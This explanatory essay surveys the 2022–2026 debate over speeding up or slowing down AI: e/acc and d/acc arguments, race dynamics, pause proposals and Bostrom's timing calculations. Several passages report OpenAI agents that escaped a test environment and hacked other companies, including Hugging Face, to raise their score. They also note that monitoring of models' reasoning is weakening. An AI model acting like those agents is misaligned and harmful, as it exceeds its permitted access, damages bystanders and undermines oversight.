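# Speeding up or slowing down AI: the accelerationist case, race dynamics and the choice to take part

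## What the dispute over speed is about

People who build, fund and regulate advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how fast to develop it. Accelerationists think the world should develop AI faster, or at least that no one should deliberately slow it. Their opponents see a race, in which each party moves faster than it would alone because it gains from arriving first, and think this leaves too little time to make the systems safe. They fear a catastrophe, meaning loss of control over AI or a disaster of similar scale, up to human extinction. Until recently, the people pressing for a slowdown were mostly academics and campaigners outside the industry. During 2026 many of the industry's scientists joined them, and by September so had the heads of several leading companies, while the US Treasury Secretary said that America could not pause.

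### What a frontier developer does

The companies at issue are AI developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. They work at the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. The public sees the frontier late. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that five days later the company announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems.

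A model of this kind begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers. The developer runs a vast body of text through it and has a program adjust the numbers until the network predicts the text well. The developer then trains the model on tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and strengthens whatever behaviour scored highly. The finished model can answer questions, and it can also work as an agent for hours at a time, running programs, operating a computer and handing jobs to other agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the work of developing such models into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

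Both kinds of work use compute, the processing power that comes from specialised chips and the electricity to run them. A developer has to divide its compute between training the next model, running experiments and serving customers. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wrote that the field had learned to "turn energy into compute, and compute into intelligence". The remark is from the comments on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies. Anthropic similarly argues that ideas as large as the transformer, the network design behind current models, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. In its account, the speed of this work depends mostly on how many experiments researchers can run at once.

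### Why capabilities can outrun alignment

Capabilities are what a model can do. Alignment means both the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend and the state of a system that does so. A system can be capable without being aligned, as an incident in summer 2026 shows. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills inside a locked environment when the agents got out, reached the open internet and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to raise their score. The hacking showed impressive capability, but nobody had asked the agents to do it.

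Capabilities and alignment can advance at different rates partly because capabilities are easier to measure. Many capabilities have tests with right answers, so a developer knows within hours whether a change helped. On SWE-bench, which gives a model a real software project with a real bug to fix, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Alignment has no such test, because it depends on how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tried, including those that arise only once it is more capable. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards this problem of generalisation as the fundamental one. OpenAI had invested heavily in monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and Pachocki reports that this kind of monitoring is becoming less effective.

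Developers also choose what to improve. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but prioritizes automating AI research, including research on alignment. So the gap between capabilities and alignment depends partly on where companies put their effort, and competition affects that choice.

However, progress in capabilities and alignment is linked, because capable models can do alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using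 about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Still, holding capabilities back could also hold back some alignment work.

### AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then continue the research. Many people expect it to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Writers use the term for different degrees of automation. Anthropic reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and in June 2026 the company wrote that "we are not there yet". Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry.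 The statements differ partly because Amodei was describing a process that had begun and the company was describing its end point, though events over the summer may also explain some of the difference.

The strict sense matters because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose the steps of AI research happen one after another, and AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast. The whole then runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work at ten times the old speed, research goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI were infinitely fast, the speedup could not exceed ten while people did the remaining tenth at their usual pace. If AI did 99% of the work, the limit would be a hundred. Once no human step remains, that limit disappears, and the pace depends on the supply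 of compute and the speed of finding more efficient methods.

Evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI development comes mostly from the developers. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was a fourfold gain in output, which Anthropic also thinks is too high. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that agents at OpenAI were doing three days' work for every day that the human researchers did.

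AI has been slower to take over judgement about what to try next. Anthropic selected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model of November 2025. The selection favoured the models, since the human had chosen poorly each time. When the researcher's move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. On these figures, people still contributed judgement that the models lacked, though less than in November.

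### Four questions that people run together

A good deal of the argument over speed consists of people answering one question and taking themselves to have answered another. Four need separate treatment:

- Is faster AI good?
- Is it possible to slow it down?
- If one party slowed, who would gain?
- Should a given person or company take part at all?

Whether faster AI is good depends on both the harm done by delay and the risks of haste, and strong feelings about one are not evidence about the other. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes of a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, yet he argues for slowing down in the same essay.

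A slowdown could be desirable but infeasible. Anthropic says a meaningful one would require several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The company notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

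A single developer, by contrast, could pause tomorrow, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who is in front. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that nobody raced. If so, a company's refusal to slow down alone is not evidence of whether it wants everyone to slow down. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, did not address this in September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their appeals as a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they bind. Better evidence for that suspicion is that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, as Alex Bores,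 a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed out.

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether to take part in developing it, as two colleagues at Anthropic did. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left in September 2026 rather than contribute to what Coxon called a race to self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed about the danger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and conceded that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But Hubinger had not resigned and thought the company was trying its best.

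### The range of positions

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, would accelerate without limits. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a selective variant, d/acc, that puts defensive and decentralising technologies first.

Amodei represents the case for building carefully at the frontier. On this view, a company with market success and good practices can induce rivals to adopt those practices, which Anthropic calls a race to the top. Pachocki can represent the case for pacing together, in which companies slow, but don't stop, capability gains so that safety work can keep up. He thinks OpenAI should withhold further scaling on its own where necessary, but that no company can do enough alone.

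A pause means stopping development of more capable models, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Joep Meindertsma, founder of the campaign group PauseAI, wants a pause imposed by international treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders goes furthest by pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

These positions overlap, and the people who hold them do not always keep to the labels. Amodei signed the pacing statement and has become the best-known advocate of pacing. In June, Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause and expected to join one if other frontier developers verifiably did so. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are just about compatible if we read the June one as being about an option for later and the November one as being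 about policy now.

### From 2022 to December 2026

- 2022: e/acc begins online.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- November 2023: Buterin sets out d/acc.
- October 2025: the same institute publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic discloses the hacking skill of its unreleased model Claude Mythos.
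- 4 June 2026: Anthropic calls for the option of a coordinated pause.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach.
- July 2026: employees of frontier companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 6 September 2026: OpenAI publishes Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026).
- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of rival developers endorse it.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
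- November 2026: Amodei proposes speed limits in law, and the United States prepares a dialogue with China on superintelligence.

The camps have shifted a good deal. Amodei thought the 2023 pause proposal made little sense when it appeared, because people could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of the time. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, was talking about a need to pace development. On 12 September, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz added that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

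Only four days earlier the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that by November, however, he was saying that the two countries would go on competing but must work together to reduce the risks, with shared testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

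None of this yet sets a binding limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the September accord as a one-page pact that leaves the companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". OpenAI presented a range of more autonomous products on the day of the signing. Going into December, the speed limits that Amodei wants in law were still an early outline.

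## The accelerationist case

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in May 2022, when Guillaume Verdon, who now runs the chip start-up Extropic, announced it under the name Beff Jezos. The response was a mix of enthusiasm and bafflement, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. In the conversation transcribed in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon said that he and a few others had been meeting in Twitter's audio rooms to talk about the meaning of life. They bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI. They saw people in both camps as hall monitors who wanted to control everyone else.

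The movement's main statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), appeared that July and derived a case for faster growth from physics. A second source of doctrine is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which promises every child a patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published that October, extended the argument to technology in general, called preventable deaths that result from slowing AI "a form of murder", and listed Jezos and bayeslord among its patron saints.

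In the 1990s, the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as an intelligence that builds itself through human beings. Verdon and bayeslord credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Andreessen borrows Land's term "techno-capital machine" for the loop in which markets pay for technology and technology enlarges markets. Land expected this process to leave humanity behind and did not mind. Andreessen disagrees, insisting that the machine serves humanity.

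Verdon is closer to Land. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* declares no particular allegiance to biological life and expects intelligence to move to other materials to spread to the stars. The two men therefore give incompatible reassurances to critics who fear that AI will displace humanity. Andreessen says it won't happen because AI is a tool that people own and control, while Verdon says a successor would be nothing to fear. Many ordinary supporters have little theory behind their views. A commenter in the forum discussion *What is up with e/acc* describes most of them as apolitical people who like new technology, think a rogue AI very unlikely, and see slowing AI as much like banning penicillin.

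### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and bayeslord's physical argument has roughly these steps:

1. Matter exposed to a flow of energy tends to arrange itself so as to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy.
2. Life does this, intelligence does it better, and a market civilisation does it better still.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
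4. People should help this process along and not slow it down.

The physics comes from work by Jeremy England on how driven matter organises itself, and behind that from the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, the theorem compares a process with the same process run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy that the process produces, measured in units of Boltzmann's constant. If σ is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This explains why some changes tend to last, but it does not rank possible futures. The arrangement matter ends up in also depends on which paths are open to it and how quickly it can follow them, and the theorem does not guarantee that matter will take the path that produces the most entropy. The claim that the universe favours bigger civilisations is therefore a conjecture that goes well beyond the theorem.

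Even if this were true, the last step of the argument moves from what tends to happen to what people ought to do, and the physics doesn't justify that step. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated this with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about what happens to the nutrients, but that is no reason to let her die.

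A contributor to the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* says accelerationists tend to answer this objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But this answer offers a prediction in place of a claim about what is good. If the outcome is certain, it doesn't need anyone's help. Otherwise, we need to know why it would be good.

Verdon has a better argument, which starts from his view that a universe with more consciousness is better than one with less. If growth spreads conscious minds, then growth is good, and the argument no longer needs to appeal to the will of the universe. But it now depends on whether the minds that replace us would be conscious. The *Notes* dismiss the worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences by claiming that evolution would put them at a disadvantage, but give no evidence for this. Also, someone who values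 a long future full of minds should care much more about whether it arrives than about whether it arrives a few years early.

### The argument from markets

The argument for markets is more widely accepted than the argument from physics and does not depend on it. Andreessen starts from Friedrich Hayek's observation that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people in it, so no central planner can gather it. Verdon and bayeslord add that regulators work with crude models of a chaotic system, and that a hierarchy fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt or misinformed. In a market, many developers try different approaches, and customers abandon the ones that fail. If this is right, competing developers will find and fix AI's faults better than any authority could, and rules that make them behave alike will slow them down.

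The *Notes* support this with Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result from biology that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. In a simple version for companies, suppose half the firms in an industry, all the same size, grow by 20% in a year and half do not grow, so average growth is 10%. A year later the fast growers make up about 54.5% of the industry, so if each firm keeps its pace, average growth rises to 10.9%. If every firm had grown by 10%, average growth would have stayed at 10%.

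But markets improve because some firms fail while the rest carry on. That works when a company sells a poor chatbot and goes bankrupt, but a catastrophe would destroy the successful firms and their customers along with the firm that made the mistake. Selection couldn't work after that, because there is only one civilisation. I think this is the most serious gap in the argument from markets, and showing that governments plan badly does not fill it.

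Accelerationists can answer that AI poses no danger of this kind. Andreessen writes that AI has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". *Why AI may not save the world*, a reply, objects that nobody can currently rule out AI developing goals its makers did not give it. AI also doesn't need to be alive to pose this danger. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were pursuing an objective by means nobody had asked for.

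Another answer is that markets reward good behaviour, because nobody wants to buy an AI that disobeys. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thinks the two camps differ mainly on whether markets align AI by themselves. Markets surely help, since an assistant that deletes its user's files will lose customers. But buyers can punish only the faults they notice, and they have little reason to punish harm to bystanders, such as the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked.

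Vitalik Buterin makes a historical version of this objection in *My techno-optimism* (2023), his reply to Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but denies that this happens automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern had led engineers to work on them and governments to fund the work. These examples support deliberate steering, but they are a limited model for AI because in both cases people could see the damage and had years to respond.

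Buterin also doubts that competition among many AIs would last. Some opponents of central control hope that if many companies build AIs, no AI will become much stronger than the rest. Ethereum has tried to keep a similar balance among the programs that run it, and people had to work to bring the leading program's share down from above 70% to below 45%. Buterin argues that recursive self-improvement could let the strongest AI pull ahead quickly, and that no outside force could then restore the balance. Even a stable balance among superintelligent AIs might leave humans as something like their pets.

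### The argument from concentrated power

Many people who reject the rest of the doctrine share its fear of concentrated power. Restraint needs an enforcer to decide which developers may build the strongest systems. The enforcer and the permitted developers would control a technology that everyone else has to do without. People with that sort of power have often abused it, and AI would help them keep it. Accelerationists therefore conclude that restraint is more dangerous than the AI it is meant to restrain. Andreessen expects AI regulation to produce a government-protected cartel, and Verdon, in MEXC's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?*, holds that broad acceleration is the best antidote to monopoly.

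Buterin best explains why AI makes it easier for a small group to control a country. Rulers used to depend on large numbers of soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders, and no ruler could pay attention to every part of a country. AI could remove both limits. He notes that OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, subdue a whole country.

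Speed can also concentrate power. A handful of companies lead the frontier because few others can afford the compute, even though no law reserves it for them. If AI systems automate AI research, a small lead could grow. Accelerating everyone by the same factor would not close the gap between the leader and the rest, and the same monopoly would arrive sooner. Verdon's position therefore needs something besides speed, such as openly published models and hardware that ordinary people can own. Those might well spread power, but they would also give dangerous capabilities to anyone who wanted them.

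Some forms of restraint concentrate power more than others. Licensing lets only some developers continue, whereas a limit that binds everyone gives no developer an exclusive right. In nine polls, Buterin asked his social media followers whether they would prefer a ten-year delay of advanced AI for everyone or a decade in which a single group had it to itself. Depending on the poll, the group was a company, a government or an international body. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small and his followers are not typical of the public, but the result suggests that people can dislike monopoly without wanting acceleration. An accelerationist can fairly reply that a universal limit would still need inspectors, who would themselves have power. How much power they would need depends on how easily they could detect violations.

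### The argument from inevitability

In 2025 three researchers, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI to do people's jobs. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch, and Fortune reports that Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI's American branch, called him a traitor.

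The founders defended themselves later that year in the essay *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers may delay the water but can't change where it ends up. Inventors working independently often reach the same invention at about the same time, and civilisations isolated from each other developed many of the same technologies. The founders infer that a technology arrives once its prerequisites exist and there is enough to gain from it. On this view, all work will eventually be automated whatever any person or country decides, and it is better to speed this up because the benefits will be great.

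Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had already challenged the premise in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or left alone:

- Biologists agreed to a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and then to lasting safety rules.
- Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic enhancement, although enhancement might make them more competitive and no global agreement holds all of them back.
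- Nuclear power has spread far less than it could have.
- American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for decades, while the bacterium killed about half a million people a year.

The vaccine case also helps the accelerationists, because restraint did great harm there. But it still counts against the claim that nobody can hold back a useful technology. A better reply is that the technologies in Grace's examples were easier to give up than AI would be. Countries without nuclear power could burn coal, and genetic enhancement would take a generation to produce benefits. AI is expected to bring large gains soon, and its makers can copy it cheaply. Grace's examples show that useful technologies aren't always inevitable, but they don't show that a slowdown in AI would last, especially if a rival country refused to join.

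Another problem with the argument is timing. Simultaneous invention suggests that if one inventor stops, another will get there, perhaps within a few years. But a few years matters when the dispute is over whether to take an extra year or two, as it is for Amodei. Even in the image of the stream, barriers can delay the flow. Buterin accepts that someone will eventually create superintelligence unless a world government polices every small group with a laptop, and concludes that people should use the time before then to prepare.

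Inevitability, then, is a reason to hurry only for people who already believe that earlier is better. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz makes roughly this point about Mechanize. He thinks founding the company made sense given its founders' other beliefs: that AI matching people at everything is fairly far off, that its problems will be easy to solve, and that acceleration won't make them harder. He rejects those beliefs, and the disagreement about Mechanize is mostly about them.

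### d/acc: speeding up defence first

Andreessen's answer to the misuse of AI by criminals and hostile states is that defenders can use it too. Buterin takes this further with d/acc, the idea that people should first speed up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The last refers to differential technology development, an older idea from effective altruism that people should try to change the order in which technologies arrive.

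He divides defence into four domains. Two concern the physical world, one at large scale and one at microscopic scale. The other two concern information, one where reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is and one where they cannot.

| Domain | What Buterin would speed up | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Infrastructure that survives disruption, satellite internet, ways to live without long supply chains | War and the collapse of supplies that follows it |
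| Biological | Air filtering, germ-killing far-ultraviolet light, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines that people can make locally | Natural and engineered pandemics |
| Cyber | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, cryptography that proves a fact about someone without revealing who they are | Hacking, theft and surveillance |
| Information | Fact-checking notes that need approval from across the political spectrum, prediction markets, scam warnings | Fraud, falsehood and manipulation |

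Buterin favours defence partly because it saves lives, but also because a well-defended society needs less coercion. If clean indoor air and fast vaccines stop an epidemic, nobody has to order people to stay at home. If computers are secure, the police don't have to read everyone's messages to find hackers. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with a weak central government, and he thinks technology can do the same for other societies.

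He admits that the classification is imperfect. Nuclear weapons favour attack, for example, while nuclear power favours neither side. AI is particularly hard to classify because a model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether to repair the flaws or to exploit them. The principle can still guide decisions about what to do first, such as giving defenders access before everyone else, but it can't divide general-purpose models into offensive and defensive ones.

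Buterin calls d/acc a subspecies of e/acc and shares e/acc's belief that delay is very harmful, but he disagrees with it on three points. He does not think the pursuit of profit alone will lead to the right technologies. He is wary of e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology, which seems to him to assume that the strongest power will reliably be on the right side. Most importantly, he thinks AI differs from earlier inventions, about which pessimists were usually wrong, because it is a new type of mind that could overtake humanity.

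He also acknowledges that better masks and safer browsers would not settle what to do about superintelligence. His long-term proposal is to merge with it. People would begin with tools that keep a human involved at each step, move on to brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually run their minds on computers. This is speculative, and the merger will come too late if AI that works without people improves faster than the technology for joining people to AI. So d/acc, unlike e/acc, has a reason to want more time.

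Buterin became more explicit about this in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposed legal liability for harm done by AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need fresh approval every week from several international bodies. The approval would cover all chips or none, so that the bodies could not favour one developer. This partly addresses the worry about concentrated power, though it would let a few institutions shut off most of the world's AI. In December 2025, when Senator Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres, Buterin replied that governments should build this ability to pause AI instead of slowing it immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

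Buterin and Verdon debated the two positions on a podcast that a16z reposted in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* According to Coinlive, Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) but thought it would be safer if it took eight years to arrive rather than four. Anyone who accepts that disagrees with e/acc about speed, whatever they call their own position.

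### From manifesto to campaign money

Accelerationism entered politics mainly through investors. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Andreessen had influence with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, who had invited him to a forum on AI in October 2023. An encyclopedia article on the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires led Andreessen to shift to the Trump campaign. He and his business partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024. After the election Trump made Sacks, another venture capitalist, his adviser on AI, and in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety.

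In August 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group favours one national set of AI rules over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

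Not all of this spending reflects support for e/acc. A company can want uniform national rules because complying with fifty sets of state rules is expensive. Brockman's company also called for pacing in 2026. But defeating state laws when no national law replaces them leaves developers free to move as fast as they like, which both the investors and the philosophers want.

The developers' appeals for a slowdown put accelerationists in the unfamiliar position of telling the leading companies to ignore their own warnings. Sacks's dare to OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves is consistent with the argument from markets, which is against compulsion and leaves any company free to go more slowly. Accelerationists most want to prevent a rule that binds every developer at once.

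## What delay costs and when waiting pays

A rule that slowed every developer would also delay whatever good AI is going to do, and this is the best argument for speed. Unlike the arguments from physics and inevitability, it can be quantified. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, many of those who die during a delay would otherwise have lived. Delay could also mean slower economic growth. Incomes double in 35 years at 2% annual growth, the American rate over the past 150 years, but in seven years at the 10% that some observers think AI could bring.

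About 62 million people die each year, which is 0.8% of the roughly eight billion whom extinction would kill. If we simply count deaths, and assume that superintelligence would end dying on the day it arrived, delay saves lives overall when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts. A one-year delay that cut the risk by ten points would easily exceed that threshold, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would fall far short.

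This sum is crude. New medicines need trials and factories, so deaths would not stop at once. A person who dies at 20 loses more years than one who dies at 85. The sum also leaves out people not yet born, and including them changes the answer more than any other correction.

### If every future life counts

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which has roughly 10^13 stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the region could hold 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

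Bostrom concludes that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, even though the losses from delay seem to call for the greatest possible hurry. A delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A delay of ten million years would then lose 1% of it, which is as bad as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom himself estimates that cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

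On this view the 62 million deaths a year count for very little, and almost any delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. But the view doesn't imply that people should wait forever, because a delay is only worthwhile if it reduces the risk, and other disasters could happen in the meantime.

Bostrom recognized how much depends on whether we count people who may never exist. In the last part of the same paper, he wrote that a utilitarian concerned with existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first, and he did that calculation twenty-three years later.

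### If only people alive today count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He objects to the common comparison with Russian roulette.

In his basic case, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. With superintelligence, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, then launching beats never launching when

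(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Nearly all of this depends on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The result also depends on treating a 3% chance of 1,400 years as just as good as 40 years for certain. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Even mild impatience, such as valuing each year 3% less than the one before it, lowers the limit to about 44% under his formulas.

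The calculation also leaves out outcomes worse than death. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* fears that powerful people will align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Counting such outcomes would lower the limit. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

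### Why "better than never" does not mean "now"

The 97% limit comes from comparing launching today with never launching. Most people who want a slowdown are asking for a later launch, so the relevant comparison for them is between launching today and launching later.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research would cut that chance by a tenth each year. On Bostrom's assumptions, people would live an average of 40 more years with no launch, 700 with a launch today, and about 910 with a launch after 9.4 years, even though a fifth of the people alive today would die during the wait.

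The best date comes from weighing two dangers against each other. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the chance of catastrophe falls. Waiting a little longer exposes people to *m*₀, but it also makes the eventual launch safer. The two effects balance when the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

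*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p** is 18.6%. If the risk doesn't fall, *p** is 97%, as in the basic case. The table gives this threshold for several rates of progress, along with Bostrom's best waiting times.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
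| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the risk starts high and safety improves slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and waiting achieves little if it barely improves. So people who agree about the danger can disagree about delay because they expect safety research to progress at different rates.

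If all that matters is how long existing people live, and risk falls by 10% a year, the best policy is to launch while there is still almost a one-in-five chance that everyone dies. The threshold is this high because about 2.5% of existing people die each year of waiting.

By the same formula, the risk a person should accept also depends on how long they have left to live. Someone with ten years left should want a launch once the risk falls to about 48%, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster.

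Discounting the future generally makes the best wait longer, because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that superintelligence might add. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch immediately.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant pace. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have built artificial general intelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, risk falls by 10% a year during the five years before the system is built. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for nearly four months, followed by 25% for another year. Those 16 months would cut the risk by 48%, compared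 with 41% over the previous five years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to skip the five years, if that is possible, and then pause for 16 months.

He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It relies heavily on the late burst of progress, for which he gives plausible reasons but no data. It also relies on somebody being able to stop at the right moment. If competing developers hurried to that point and then refused to pause, AI development would be faster but without the safety benefits of the pause.

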